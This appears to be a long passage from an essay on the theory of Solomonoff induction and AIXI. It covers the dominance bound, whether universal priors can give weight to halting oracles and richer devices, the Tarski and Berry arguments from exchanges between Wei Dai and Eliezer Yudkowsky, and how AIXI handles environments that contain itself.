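
The defence depends on the dominance property, which has a short proof. Let $\rho$ be any computable predictor, meaning a program that calculates a probability for the next bit from the bits so far. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive bit of a string $x$ gives $\rho(x)$, the probability it assigns to the whole string.

We can turn $\rho$ into a program that prints random strings with exactly these probabilities. The program treats an endless series of coin flips as the binary digits of a number $r$ between 0 and 1. If $\rho$ assigns probability $\tfrac14$ to the first bit being 0, the program prints 0 when $r$ is below $\tfrac14$ and 1 when it is above. It then divides the interval containing $r$ in the same way to choose the next bit. If $r$ is above $\tfrac14$ and $\rho$ now gives 1 a probability of $\tfrac23$, the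 upper two thirds of that interval stand for the string 11. They have length $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac12$, which is the probability that $\rho$ assigns to 11.

Suppose that this routine, with $\rho$ inside it, takes $c$ bits to write. A universal machine fed with coin flips reads those $c$ bits first with probability $2^{-c}$. If it does, it goes on to print $x$ with probability $\rho(x)$. The total probability that the machine prints $x$ is therefore at least the product of the two:

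$$M(x) \ge 2^{-c}\rho(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \rho(x) + c$$

A predictor's log losses on successive bits add up to minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the whole string. The second inequality therefore means that $M$'s total log loss never exceeds $\rho$'s by more than $c$ bits, however long the string is. If a scientist's forecasting method takes 10,000 bits to write and has a total log loss of 600 million bits over a long series of observations, $M$'s total is at most 600,010,000 bits. The proof does not depend on where $x$ came from, so the bound holds whether the source is a program, an oracle or an opponent who wants $M$ to fail.

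The same proof works for AIXI's mixture $\xi$ if $\rho$ also takes the agent's actions as input. Whatever AIXI does, its total log loss on the percepts it receives exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant.

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter 2007) applies the bound to coins with an uncomputable bias. A coin that lands heads with probability $\Omega$, Chaitin's constant, is outside the hypothesis class. But Laplace's rule of succession is computable, and it learns the bias of any coin from the tosses. Over a million tosses, it loses about 10 bits more than someone who knew the bias. $M$ loses at most that much plus the length of a program for Laplace's rule. More generally, if some computable predictor's average excess loss per step, relative to predicting with the true probabilities, shrinks to zero, so does $M$'s.

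### The digits of Chaitin's constant

In the biased coin example, the uncomputable number affects only how often each side comes up. A harder case is a radio beacon that broadcasts the binary digits of $\Omega$ in order. Suppose an astronomer works out the first few digits by hand, finds that they match, and becomes convinced that the beacon will keep broadcasting $\Omega$. AIXI gives this hypothesis no weight.

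The astronomer still cannot say what the next digit will be, because no program can calculate it. She cannot find even a partial pattern, because the first $n$ digits of $\Omega$ have no description much shorter than $n$ bits. Given those digits, we can work out which programs of up to $n$ bits halt, collect everything they print, and write down a string missing from the collection. That string needs a program of more than $n$ bits. Since a fixed routine produces it from the digits, a much shorter description of the digits would give us a program of at most $n$ bits that prints it, which is impossible.

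*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) uses a definition of randomness that Levin stated in terms of $M$. A sequence is random, relative to a fair coin, if the probability $M$ gives its first $n$ bits never exceeds some fixed multiple of $2^{-n}$, the coin's probability for them. The digits of $\Omega$ meet this definition, so $M$ loses at least $n$ bits, minus a constant, on the first $n$ digits. Any computable predictor must also lose nearly $n$ bits, since otherwise dominance would make $M$ lose less too. Over a million digits, the astronomer, AIXI and someone who assumes that the digits are coin flips will each lose about a million bits, so the astronomer's true belief doesn't help her predict.

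This result applies to $M$'s predictions in total, not to each one. Hutter and Muchnik found that on certain random sequences, some versions of $M$ never converge to giving each bit a probability of one half. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, showed that no version converges on every random sequence. $M$'s predictions for the beacon might therefore keep moving above and below one half, but their gains and losses cancel to within a constant.

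AIXI can use digits it cannot predict. If a second beacon repeats the first a day later, AIXI soon predicts the second almost perfectly, because "copy yesterday's signal" is a short program. If AIXI has access to both the beacon and the aliens' box, it can also learn to predict the box's answers from the beacon's digits.

### The answers of the halting box

To see how to predict the box from digits of $\Omega$, suppose $\Omega$ begins 0.110 in binary, so it lies between $\tfrac34$ and $\tfrac78$. We run all programs side by side and add $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total whenever a program $p$ halts. The total approaches $\Omega$ from below, so at some point it passes $\tfrac34$. If a program of 3 bits or fewer halted after that, it would add at least $\tfrac18$ and push the total above $\tfrac78$, which is impossible. Any such program still running at that point will therefore never halt. In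 the same way, we can use the first $L$ digits to determine whether each program of up to $L$ bits halts.

AIXI doesn't need the beacon, because one of its hypotheses already contains the digits. This hypothesis is a program that stores the first $L$ digits of $\Omega$ and uses them to answer questions about programs of up to $L$ bits. It needs $L$ bits for the digits, about $2\log_2 L$ bits to mark where they stop, and a constant $c$ for the routine. Since it answers every one of these questions correctly, AIXI's total log loss on the answers is at most

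$$L + 2\log_2 L + c$$

For programs of up to 100 bits, this is about 113 bits plus the constant $c$. There may be as many as $2^{100}$ such programs, and at one answer an hour the box would need about $10^{26}$ years to answer for all of them. Each wrong guess uses up at least one bit, so AIXI can make no more than $113 + c$ wrong guesses in that time.

Unlike the AI in Dai's story, AIXI would not keep attributing the box's success to chance. If the answers were coin flips, 200 correct ones would have probability $2^{-200}$. The program with the stored digits predicts all of them and starts with a weight of about $2^{-113}$, ignoring constants, so after 200 correct answers it is $2^{87}$ times as probable as chance. AIXI would reject the chance hypothesis after a few hundred answers, or later if the constants are large, and would then expect the box to keep answering questions of this length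 correctly.

We can check this estimate against a lemma that Barzdiņš (1968) proved in *Complexity of programs which recognize whether natural numbers not exceeding n belong*. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) states the lemma for any list of yes-or-no questions where a program can eventually confirm each "yes". For someone who already knows $n$, the answers to the first $n$ questions have a description of at most $\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant. For $n = 2^{100}$, this is 100 bits plus a constant, which agrees with the estimate from $\Omega$.

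Someone who is not told $n$ may need about twice as many bits, because the extra bits specify where the list ends. Kummer (1994), in *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets*, showed that this larger bound cannot be improved in general. A predictor that answers questions as they arrive doesn't have to specify the exact end. It can store enough information for the next power of two, and specifying that power takes far fewer bits.

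The second half of Barzdiņš's lemma shows that, for some lists of this kind, any program that must finish within a computable time limit needs a description whose length grows in proportion to $n$. We can give the box such a list, since "will this search ever succeed?" is a question about halting. Human scientists who believe in the box have limited time for each prediction, so they would lose some fixed fraction of a bit per answer on these questions. AIXI would predict the answers far better, because its loss would grow only with the logarithm of their number.

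AIXI doesn't have to fix $L$ in advance either. Another of its hypotheses generates the digits by coin flips, a few more each time someone asks about a longer program. If the flips match $\Omega$, all the answers are right. This hypothesis is about as close to a halting oracle as AIXI's class allows, but the probability that endless coin flips match all of $\Omega$ is zero. AIXI's log loss grows by about one bit for each extra bit of program length, without limit. A reasoner who gave a halting oracle a prior weight of $2^{-50}$, and who could work out what an oracle would answer, would never lose more than 50 bits. AIXI's disadvantage compared with this reasoner grows slowly, since AIXI loses a thousand bits only after questions about programs roughly a thousand bits long.

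### Predicting without believing

AIXI can therefore expect each of the box's next million answers to be right and still be certain that the box will eventually make a mistake. Hutter criticised an older theory, Laplace's rule, for a similar combination. After $n$ ravens, all black, the rule gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+k+1)$ that the next $k$ are all black. After a million black ravens, it gives a probability of nearly 1 that the next raven is black, but only about 1/2 that the next million all are. It gives zero probability to the claim that every raven in an endless series is black. Hutter calls this the zero prior problem and says that it contradicts scientific practice. He considers replacing strict generalisations with claims like "at least 99 per cent of ravens are black", but finds this unattractive. He counts it as an advantage of $M$ that it can come to give a high probability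 to all ravens being black.

AIXI has the same problem with the box as Laplace's rule has with the ravens. Someone who defends AIXI by saying that predicting the next answer is enough can no longer use Hutter's argument against Laplace's rule, because the same defense would work for that rule.

"All ravens are black" tells us what colour the next raven will be, so a reasoner who cannot believe it predicts worse. On a million black ravens, Laplace's rule loses about 20 bits, and the loss keeps growing, while a reasoner who gives the generalisation some weight loses no more than a constant. By contrast, "The box answers every halting question correctly" does not tell a person what the next answer will be unless she can work out whether the program halts. When her belief helps her, for example because she can prove that a program never halts, her way of using it is a computable method, and dominance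 ensures that AIXI does nearly as well.

Dai replied that a person might express her beliefs in a notation that no computer can evaluate. Let the busy beaver number $BB(n)$ be the largest number that any halting program of up to $n$ bits prints. $BB(n)$ grows faster than any computable function. Suppose she thinks the next bit will be 0 with probability $1/BB(100)$, and a correct bet on 0 pays $BB(101)$. She can't calculate either number, but she can prove that the bet is worth at least 1 on average, because $BB(101)$ is at least $BB(100)$. The dominance theorem covers only predictors whose probabilities a program can calculate, so it doesn't apply to her.

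Beating AIXI at prediction this way would be too easy. For every question, someone could write "the probability that the box answers 'halts' is 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't." If the box is an oracle, their log loss would be zero even if they knew none of the answers, and few people would call that predicting. Dai's point is stronger when it is about decisions, because a proof that one action is better than another can guide a choice even if nobody can calculate the value of either. He noted that Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement, already reasons in a similar way.

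### Uncomputable people and large constants

Dai accepted that a person whose thinking is computable could not beat Solomonoff's predictor in a prediction game. But a world with halting oracles might contain people who use one to think. If AIXI sees the oracle's answers whenever such a person does, it loses little, because her method of using the answers is still computable. If she consults an oracle privately, the theorem doesn't limit how much worse AIXI does than she does. She could predict all the box's answers about programs of up to 100 bits with no loss, compared with AIXI's $113 + c$ bits. She could also predict a million digits from the beacon with no loss, compared with about a million bits for AIXI.

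AIXI would lose to her on questions it has the power to answer, since anything that could calculate $M$ exactly could also solve the halting problem. AIXI uses this power only to weigh its hypotheses, which cannot use it themselves. Yudkowsky's defence therefore assumes that the people in an uncomputable world are computable. This may be true, but much of the reason to think brains are computable is that physics seems to be.

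The constant in the theorem may also be large. If a scientist's way of thinking takes a billion bits to write as a program, the theorem allows AIXI to lose a billion bits more than she does, which is enough for a wrong guess at each of a billion steps. Hutter considers a constant of 100 reasonable, and perhaps even $2^{30}$ (about a billion), but not $2^{500}$. He acknowledges that $M$'s predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary.

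His remedy is to give $M$ everything we already know before asking it to predict. The constant is then the length of the extra program needed on top of that knowledge. A similar effect occurs when a predictor sees the same picture repeatedly. If the picture contains a million bits of detail, the basic bound allows about a million errors. But after one viewing the predictor needs only a short instruction to repeat the picture, and a sharper bound allows only a few more errors. A scientist's methods are partly in textbooks, so an AIXI that had read those textbooks would need a much shorter program to reproduce her predictions.

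The constant also stops mattering once there is enough data. However, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that no computable approximation to Solomonoff's predictor behaves as it does in the long run. Anyone who has to use an approximation therefore cannot rely on the long run, and in the short run the predictions depend on the choice of universal machine. This is a problem for practical methods but not for AIXI itself, which needs no approximation.

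### Guesses, bets and untried actions

A good log loss does not guarantee good decisions. Dai imagined an opponent with a hypercomputer, a machine that can do uncomputable calculations. In effect, the opponent uses Putnam's recipe and always produces the bit that is less probable under $M$, so someone who guesses the more probable bit is wrong every time. Always guessing 0 would do better, because it is right whenever $M$ gives 1 the higher probability, which happens infinitely often.

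Levin's definition of randomness implies that the gap is very large. As in Putnam's proof, the predictor gives the first $n$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, so the sequence counts as random. Hutter and Muchnik note that random sequences obey the law of large numbers, so about half the bits are 0. In a million rounds, someone who always guesses 0 is right about 500,000 times, while someone who uses $M$ is never right.

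Yudkowsky answered that the fair measure is log loss, on which $M$ does almost as well as a fair coin. If a program for a fair coin takes 10 bits, $M$ loses at most 10 bits more than the coin over the endless game. The amounts by which its probability for the correct bit falls short of one half then add up to no more than about 3.5, so they must shrink towards zero, and $M$'s predictions approach those for a series of coin flips. But the game rewards a correct guess regardless of confidence, so even a tiny preference for the wrong bit loses the whole prize. A player who tossed a coin would win about half the time, as long as the opponent could not foresee the toss. Yudkowsky also asked whether $M$ would ever do badly without an opponent cleverer than itself.

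He gave his own version of the game, in which the player chooses between two doors, one hiding a lady and the other a tiger. Suppose an opponent has worked out in advance which door AIXI will choose in each round and put the tiger there. Unlike $M$, AIXI takes its own actions as input, so it can consider the short hypothesis that the tiger is always behind whichever door it opens. This hypothesis predicts everything that happens, so AIXI's total log loss never exceeds its length.

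The hypothesis is still false. The animals were already in place, so AIXI would have found the lady if it had opened the other door. In any series of rounds, either always opening the left door or always opening the right door would have found her at least half the time, while AIXI never finds her. The dominance theorem covers only AIXI's predictions about the doors it opens, which are excellent. Its predictions about the other doors are wrong. AIXI can also have false beliefs about untried actions in a computable world, because it may fail to explore. The difference is that here it gives the true environment no weight, which never happens in a computable world.

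### A bet on busy beavers

When Yudkowsky asked for a more natural case, Dai proposed a betting game without an opponent. The bits are nearly all 1s, but a 0 appears after a run of $BB(1)$ 1s, then after runs of $BB(2)$, $BB(4)$, $BB(8)$ and so on. If we scale up his prizes, the player chooses in each round between a safe bet that pays one coin and a long shot that pays $2^{100}$ coins if the next bit is 0. Someone who knows the rule should take the safe bet in every round, except perhaps the first few. Anyone who kept betting on 0 would eventually win $2^{100}$ coins, but would have given up far more coins from safe bets while waiting.

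A player who uses $M$ keeps betting on unlikely outcomes. Hutter found that after $n$ 1s in a row, $M$ gives 0 a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $n$. This probability is higher than usual when $n$ has a short description, so $M$ gives the sun a higher chance of not rising on day $2^{20}$ than on an ordinary day nearby. Hutter calls such values of $n$ "magic numbers" and points out that treating them differently is not completely absurd, since people rightly expected software problems on 1 January 2000.

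In Dai's game, $M$ gives 0 a probability above $2^{-100}$ whenever the round number has a description shorter than about 100 bits, given the bits so far, such as when the current run is exactly twice as long as the last one. The player then bets on 0 and loses, because each new busy beaver number eventually takes far more than 100 bits to describe, even for someone who knows the previous ones. If the 1s never stopped, Hutter's bound would limit how often $M$ could make this mistake. But every 0 creates a new set of round numbers with short descriptions, so the player gives up more coins in every run.

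The person who always takes the safe bet knows the rule, and $M$ has to start without it. $M$ doesn't learn to always take the safe bet, even though the policy is very simple, because its mistakes have almost no effect on log loss. Giving 0 a probability of $2^{-99}$ when the next bit is 1 adds less than $10^{-29}$ bits to the log loss, but in this game it can cost a whole coin.

The player gives up an unlimited number of coins, but they become a negligible share of the total, because fewer than about $2^{100}$ round numbers in each run have such short descriptions and the runs soon become far longer. Dai therefore described a second version, in which each 0 appears at the first round whose number has no description of 100 bits or fewer, given the earlier 0s. In this version the long shot looks worthwhile under $M$ in nearly every round, so the player takes it and nearly always loses. But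 this rule is less natural than the first, because it depends on the same measure of complexity that $M$ uses, so the game is again tailored to defeat $M$.

Yudkowsky later found part of Dai's argument potentially convincing. He allowed that in a world with hypercomputers, an agent reasoning in a richer logical language might sometimes make better decisions than one using Solomonoff's prior, though not better predictions of its observations.

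In all these games, the player sees the rewards. With discounting, only finitely many of the box's answers can make much difference to AIXI's rewards, so its certainty that the box will eventually fail has little effect on what it does. That certainty would matter more to an agent with other goals, such as someone deciding whether to leave the box to descendants who will go on asking it longer and longer questions after she dies. If she had AIXI's hypotheses, she would be certain that the box would one day give them a wrong answer, however many correct answers she had seen.

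## Would a broader prior remove the problem?

We could add the halting oracle to AIXI's prior as one more hypothesis, but the aliens could then come back with a different device that the repaired prior leaves out. Several people have therefore looked for a larger class of hypotheses that would never need repairing.

### Machines that change their output

Solomonoff's machine cannot erase what it has printed. Schmidhuber drops this rule in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). His general Turing machines can change earlier digits, and a program describes a sequence if it changes each digit only finitely many times. Someone watching the machine may never know which digits are final.

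The halting sequence has a short program on such a machine, because each digit can start at 0 and change to 1 if the corresponding program halts.

Other programs flip a digit back and forth forever and so describe nothing, which makes a prior over all programs hard to work with. Schmidhuber therefore defines an intermediate kind of machine that can change its output only to something later in alphabetical order. It can change 0110 to 0111 or 1000, but can't change either back. On this machine every digit eventually settles. The first can change only once, from 0 to 1, after which the second can change only once, and so on. The program for the halting sequence runs on this machine because it only changes 0s to 1s. Chaitin's constant $\Omega$ also has a program on this machine, since a program can approximate it with estimates that never fall.

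Let $M_E(x)$ be the probability that a universal machine of this intermediate kind, given coin flips as input, settles on an output that begins with $x$. If the program for $\Omega$ has $c$ bits, $M_E$ gives the first $n$ digits of $\Omega$ a probability of at least $2^{-c}$ for every $n$. Over the first million digits from the radio beacon, $M$ loses about a million bits, while $M_E$ loses at most $c$ bits however long the broadcast continues. Schmidhuber proves that $M_E$ never falls below a fixed fraction of $M$, while $M$ can fall below any fraction of $M_E$, however small.

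$M_E$ is also limit computable, because each of its values is the difference between two lower semicomputable numbers, as Schmidhuber shows. Leike and Hutter's requirement that an ideal be limit computable therefore gives no reason to prefer $M$ to $M_E$. Yudkowsky's argument that $M$ does about as well as any computable predictor gives no reason either. Abram Demski pointed out in the 2009 exchange with Dai that other uncomputable priors dominate $M$, so they have the same advantage.

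Demski also saw why the gain might not matter in practice. Anyone who predicts with $M_E$, as with $M$, has to stop approximating at some point. This leaves them with a computable predictor, and $M$ does nearly as well as any of those. But an ideal reasoner like AIXI doesn't have to stop, so the million bits would be a real gain for it.

### What the revising machines leave out

Whether $M_E$ gives a hypothesis any weight can depend on how the outputs are labelled. Suppose the aliens' box goes through all programs in order and displays 1 for "halts" and 0 for "never halts". $M_E$ gives some weight to the hypothesis that the box is always right. If the aliens swap the two labels, $M_E$ gives the same hypothesis no weight. The obvious program, which assumes that each program never halts until it sees it halt, would now have to change 1s to 0s, which the machine does not allow. No other program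 can produce the swapped sequence either. If one could, we would have estimates of the halting sequence that approach it from above as well as from below, and we could use them to compute it, which is impossible.

We could close this gap by averaging $M_E$ with its mirror image, but other gaps would remain. Schmidhuber's paper includes a proof by Hutter that no limit-computable prior dominates all the rest. Take any limit-computable prior $P$ that gives every whole number a positive probability. Divide the numbers into blocks, with 1 to 3 in the first, 4 to 8 in the second, 9 to 15 in the third, and so on, so that the $n$th block has $2n+1$ members. In each block, find the number with the lowest probability under $P$, multiply that probability by $n$, and set the probabilities of the other numbers to zero.

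The least likely number in the $n$th block has at most a fraction $\tfrac{1}{2n+1}$ of the block's probability, so $n$ times its probability is less than half of the block's. The new probabilities therefore add up to less than 1, as they should. In the $n$th block, the new prior gives some number $n$ times the probability that $P$ does. Because that factor grows without limit, $P$ doesn't dominate the new prior. The new prior is also limit computable, because the choice of number in each block settles down as the estimates of $P$ converge. Under Hutter's rule, small changes in the estimates don't alter the choice, so it cannot switch forever between two nearly tied numbers.

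A prior over all the general machines would give weight to every limit-computable sequence, but it would not be limit computable. Schmidhuber shows that no revising program can settle on the right answer about which revising programs settle. He notes that someone who believes only in describable things can reject this prior, because no general machine can describe it.

Schmidhuber prefers a narrower prior. He notes that if the apparent noise in our universe came from something like the halting sequence, we might never be able to show that it wasn't random. His "speed prior" makes a computation half as likely each time its running time doubles, which strongly disfavours the sequences that $M_E$ was designed to include. He asks why a theory that takes computing time into account should impose only the arbitrary requirement that a program finish eventually. This is a reasonable bet about how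 the world works, but it does not answer Dai, because the speed prior also gives the oracle no weight.

### Machines with an oracle

A more direct approach is to give the universal machine a halting oracle, so that its programs can check at any step whether a given ordinary program halts.

This machine can print exactly the infinite sequences that a general revising machine can settle on. To print a digit, it runs the revising program for a while and then uses the oracle to check whether that digit will ever change again, which amounts to checking whether a program that waits for a change will halt. If the digit won't change, the machine prints it. Otherwise, it runs the program further. Conversely, a revising machine can do without the oracle by assuming that each program never halts and redoing its work whenever an assumption proves wrong.

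A prior based on this machine gives weight to the aliens' box however they label its answers. But suppose they return with a second box that shows whether programs that use the first box will halt. Could any program that uses the first box compute the second box's answers?

The halting proof shows that none of these programs can do the second box's job. If one of them, $H$, did, we could write another, $D$, that runs $H$ on $D$'s own code and then does the opposite of what $H$ predicts. $D$ uses nothing beyond the first box, so $H$ should predict its behavior correctly, but $H$ gets it wrong.

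So the new prior gives no weight to the hypothesis that the second box is always right. If we build the second box into the machine, the same proof applies to a third, and so on up the arithmetical hierarchy. Dai observed in 2005 that a more powerful machine "just moves the problem up to a higher level".

We could try to cover every level at once by giving the first oracle prior a weight of one half, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. This mixture includes every sequence that a formula of arithmetic can define. It still leaves out a box that decides every statement of arithmetic. Any level of the hierarchy that could produce that box's answers could also answer the halting questions of the level above, which we have just shown to be impossible.

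### Descriptions in set theory

Dai had earlier proposed skipping this whole ladder by measuring complexity in a formal set theory instead of in programs. Set theory is a language that can express nearly all of mathematics with a few symbols, such as those for "not", "for every" and "is a member of". A description is a formula that exactly one object satisfies. If the language has $n$ symbols, each description of length $l$ adds $n^{-l}$ to the object's prior weight. In a ten-symbol language, a 50-symbol description adds $10^{-50}$. Each description needs a symbol to mark its end, since otherwise the total weight would be infinite.

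Under Dai's prior, a description no longer has to say how to compute the sequence it defines. The one-sentence definition of the halting sequence has a fairly short translation into set theory, and so do definitions of the answers of all the boxes so far. The prior gives weight to them all.

A drawback of the broader prior is that we may be unable to tell what a description describes. A commenter on Dai's 2012 post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asked about the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, and the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it. Dai replied that the description adds to the probability of 0 if the hypothesis is true and of 1 if it is false, whether or not anyone can find out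 which. He compared this to deciding whether to look for a fast algorithm without knowing whether P equals NP. Using his prior therefore means assuming that statements about infinite sets are definitely true or false, even where no accepted axioms decide them.

### The argument from Tarski's theorem

Dai soon found a device that even this prior leaves out. It decides the truth of every statement in the language of set theory.

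Tarski's theorem explains why. Suppose a formula of the language picked out exactly the true sentences of that language, which we can refer to by number. A standard technique would let us write a sentence that says "sentence number $k$ is not true", where $k$ is its own number. That sentence would be true if and only if it was not true. The formula therefore can't exist. Dai's argument then has five steps:

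1. The prior gives weight only to what its own language can describe.
2. A description of the device's answers would define truth for that language.
3. By Tarski's theorem, the language cannot define its own truth.
4. The prior therefore gives zero probability to the claim that the device is always right.
5. A perfect reasoner would give this claim a small positive probability.

The first four steps are sound if every statement in the language is definitely true or false. The fifth relies on the unstated premise that a perfect reasoner can understand the claim. We state the claim using the word "true", which has no equivalent in the language. Someone who could think only in formulas of set theory could not doubt the claim about the device, because they could not formulate it.

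In 2012 Yudkowsky gave a reply of this kind, arguing that the device should be inconceivable to the agent, not just improbable. If the device is part of the universe and answers every question about it, we can ask the device whether it will answer "no" to this question. Neither answer can be right, so no such device is possible and its correct probability is zero.

Dai answered that his device decides only statements in one mathematical language. That language can't describe the device, so nobody can use the language to ask the troublesome question. The aliens' first box avoided contradiction in the same way, since it was only supposed to give correct answers about ordinary programs. Yudkowsky's reply therefore rules out a device that can answer every question about its own world, but not the one Dai had in mind. A reasoner who can't conceive of a possible device seems no closer to perfection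 than one who is certain that the device doesn't exist.

### Is there a definite set of all truths?

The two then disagreed about whether a stronger logic could describe the device. First-order logic allows statements about all objects, and second-order logic also allows statements about all properties those objects might have. A few second-order axioms can therefore specify the whole numbers uniquely, which no list of first-order axioms can do. Yudkowsky hoped to base a better form of induction on second-order logic.

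He suggested a way to describe Dai's device in this logic. We can treat any set as a miniature universe by asking which sentences would be true if only its members existed, and second-order logic can express that question. Perhaps the device prints "true" for a sentence when it is true in every miniature universe that satisfies a fixed finite list of axioms for set theory.

Dai tested this on the sentence "the axioms of set theory are false". He thought that the universe of all sets satisfies the axioms, so Dai's device would print "false". But he also thought that this universe is larger than any set, and that no single set is big enough to satisfy the axioms. The sentence would then be true in every miniature universe, so Yudkowsky's device would print "true".

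Yudkowsky replied that some sets might be large enough to satisfy the axioms. His device would then print "false" as well, so its answer would depend on which universe of sets it operated in. He doubted that there was one all-inclusive universe for "all truths" to be about. Both said that the question was beyond their expertise.

A larger universe would not fix Yudkowsky's description. It might remove the disagreement about this sentence, but Tarski's theorem guarantees a disagreement about another, because the language can describe his device but not Dai's. Yudkowsky's doubt that an all-inclusive universe exists is more serious. If there is no such universe, "every truth of set theory" does not specify a definite set of answers, so there is no definite device for the prior to leave out.

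This doubt applies only to languages meant to describe everything. Hardly anyone doubts that statements about whole numbers are definitely true or false, so the argument works against a prior based on the language of arithmetic. A prior based on set theory can describe the device that the arithmetical prior leaves out. In the same way, any language with a definite subject leaves out a definite device that a richer language can describe.

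### The argument from Berry's paradox

In 2009, Dai based his second argument on Berry's paradox. The phrase "the smallest whole number that no phrase of fewer than twenty words can define" seems to define that number, yet it has only fourteen words.

The probabilities in any prior $P$ over whole numbers add up to at most 1, so some numbers must have extremely low ones. Let $x$ be the smallest number with a probability below $1/3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is a tower of exponents, $3^{3^{3^{\cdots}}}$, with more than seven trillion 3s. We have just described $x$ in one sentence, so by Occam's razor it should have a much higher probability than $P$ gives it. Since $P$ could be any prior, no prior captures Occam's razor.

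Some commenters replied that the description of $x$ has to include a description of $P$, which might be long. They are right, but the threshold is so low that this hardly matters. Suppose $P$ takes a million symbols to define, in a language with ten symbols. Then $x$ should get a weight of roughly $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, which is still vastly more than $1/3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$. The argument fails only if the definition of $P$ is too long for anyone to write down.

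Another commenter objected that Solomonoff's theory would not count the sentence as a description, because nobody can use it to compute $x$. Dai agreed, but thought that a correct theory should count it. When someone asked why, he said that we can't rule out uncomputable physics that would let someone build a device to find $x$ and show it to us.

For the Solomonoff prior, the aliens' first box would be such a device. With a threshold of $2^{-1000}$, $x$ has at most about a thousand binary digits and fits on a page. A program can approximate Solomonoff probabilities from below, so "will the estimates for all the numbers up to $N$ eventually exceed the threshold?" is a halting question. The answer is "yes" if $N$ is less than $x$ and "no" otherwise, if we count a probability exactly equal to the threshold as below it. Scientists with the box could find $x$ by halving the range with each question,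 which would take about a thousand questions, or six weeks at one an hour. A reasoner with the Solomonoff prior would have given that number a probability of at most $2^{-1000}$, while one whose prior allowed for oracles could have given it much more, because this procedure has a short description.

Dai's answer shows that the Berry argument tacitly assumes that something in the world might turn the short description of $x$ into $x$ itself. If nothing can, the description gives us no reason to expect $x$ more than any other number of its size. So the Berry argument relies on the same assumption as the Tarski argument, that we should take seriously the possibility of a device more powerful than the prior allows.

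Contrary to Dai, one commenter concluded that $x$ should not have a high probability, even though its description is short. If no prior can satisfy an intuition, perhaps we should give it up. This seems right for the strongest form of the intuition, that every short description deserves weight, even one that refers to the prior itself. That demand contradicts itself, as Berry's phrase does, so failing to meet it is not a flaw in a prior.

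### A version without Occam's razor

Demski had made two related objections in 2009. He questioned whether a description's length alone should determine its probability. He also suspected that $x$ was not well defined, since a truly universal prior would have to cover every level of language, including the one we use to define $x$.

Dai answered the second objection by pointing out that $x$ is well defined whenever $P$ is. Defining $x$ requires a language at most one level above the one that defines $P$. A problem arises only if we try to talk about all well-defined priors at once.

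To meet the first objection, he gave a version that does not mention Occam's razor. For each $n$, find the first object to which $P$ gives a probability below $1/3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow n$, and let a new prior give it $1/3^n$. These probabilities add up to at most one half, and we can scale down $P$'s probabilities for all other objects to fill the rest. For $n = 2$, $P$ gives the object less than one chance in 7.6 trillion, while the new prior gives it one in nine. If that object turns up, $P$ loses at least 39 bits more than the new prior. For $n = 3$, the difference is too large to write out in ordinary notation. The difference grows without limit as $n$ increases, so $P$ does not dominate the new prior.

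This is Hutter's construction with faster-growing numbers and without the requirement that the priors be limit computable. It assumes nothing about devices or short descriptions. But it shows only that another prior would do far better if certain objects occurred, and it gives no reason to expect them. $P$ would do better than the new prior on most other objects, though only by a limited amount.

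### How much do the arguments prove?

Dai's arguments show that for any prior we can define precisely, someone with a slightly richer language can state a hypothesis that the prior leaves out. They do not show that every prior leaves out the same hypothesis. We can give any of the devices described so far a small weight in an extended prior, but we can then use the same arguments to construct a new device that the extended prior leaves out.

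A commenter suggested doing something like this as the need arises, so that if somebody built a device that did uncomputable things, we would redefine "computable" to include whatever it does. People probably would react that way, but an agent couldn't do so using Bayes' rule, which only redistributes weight among hypotheses the agent already has. The agent would need another rule to determine when the evidence is strong enough to justify adding a hypothesis. That rule would then determine which hypotheses the agent considers, which the prior was supposed to do.

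Dai's stronger suggestion, that induction can't be formalised at all, does not follow, because it would require people to be willing to believe in every device in the endless series. If human reasoning follows some program, that program determines which devices a person would ever take seriously, and a formal prior could give weight to each of them. The person could not recognise the prior as complete, because once shown it, she could describe the next device, which the prior leaves out, and find that she took it seriously too. So the arguments may show only that we could never write down such a prior and know that it was the right one.

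In the 2012 discussion, Dai said he would be satisfied by either a method of induction that gives some weight, for any formal language, to a device that decides all its truths, or an explanation from reasonable principles of why such devices deserve none. Yudkowsky replied that the first demand conflicts with Tarski's theorem, because whatever set of languages "any formal language" refers to, no language in the set can define truth for all of them. He was still working out how to deal with this, but doubted that induction was at fault. Dai agreed that the problem was wider than attempts to generalise Solomonoff's theory, but was not satisfied with the theory or with any improvement he could foresee.

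One could still take the second alternative and argue that an ideal reasoner must be limit computable, and that devices beyond its reach therefore deserve no weight. But this requirement concerns what a reasoner can do, so it doesn't address Dai's question about what the world might contain.

Dai still counted the subject among his unsolved problems in November 2025. *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, his list of problems that he had tried to make clear to others and that might need further explanation, includes Solomonoff induction and links to the 2012 post. A reader asked in the comments whether anyone outside the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, had made progress on any of the problems. Dai could think of little, and none of the work he mentioned was about Solomonoff induction.

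## Can an ideal agent reason about a world that contains itself?

AIXI can dismiss halting oracles if none exist, but its hypothesis class also leaves out AIXI itself. Suppose two AIXIs play matching pennies. At each step, both show one side of a coin. One player gets a reward of 1 if the sides match, and the other gets it if they differ. Each player's environment consists of the rules and its opponent. No program can approximate an AIXI's moves from below, so each player gives its true environment no weight. The guarantees that AIXI's predictions and value estimates converge on the truth assume that the true environment has some weight, so they don't apply here.

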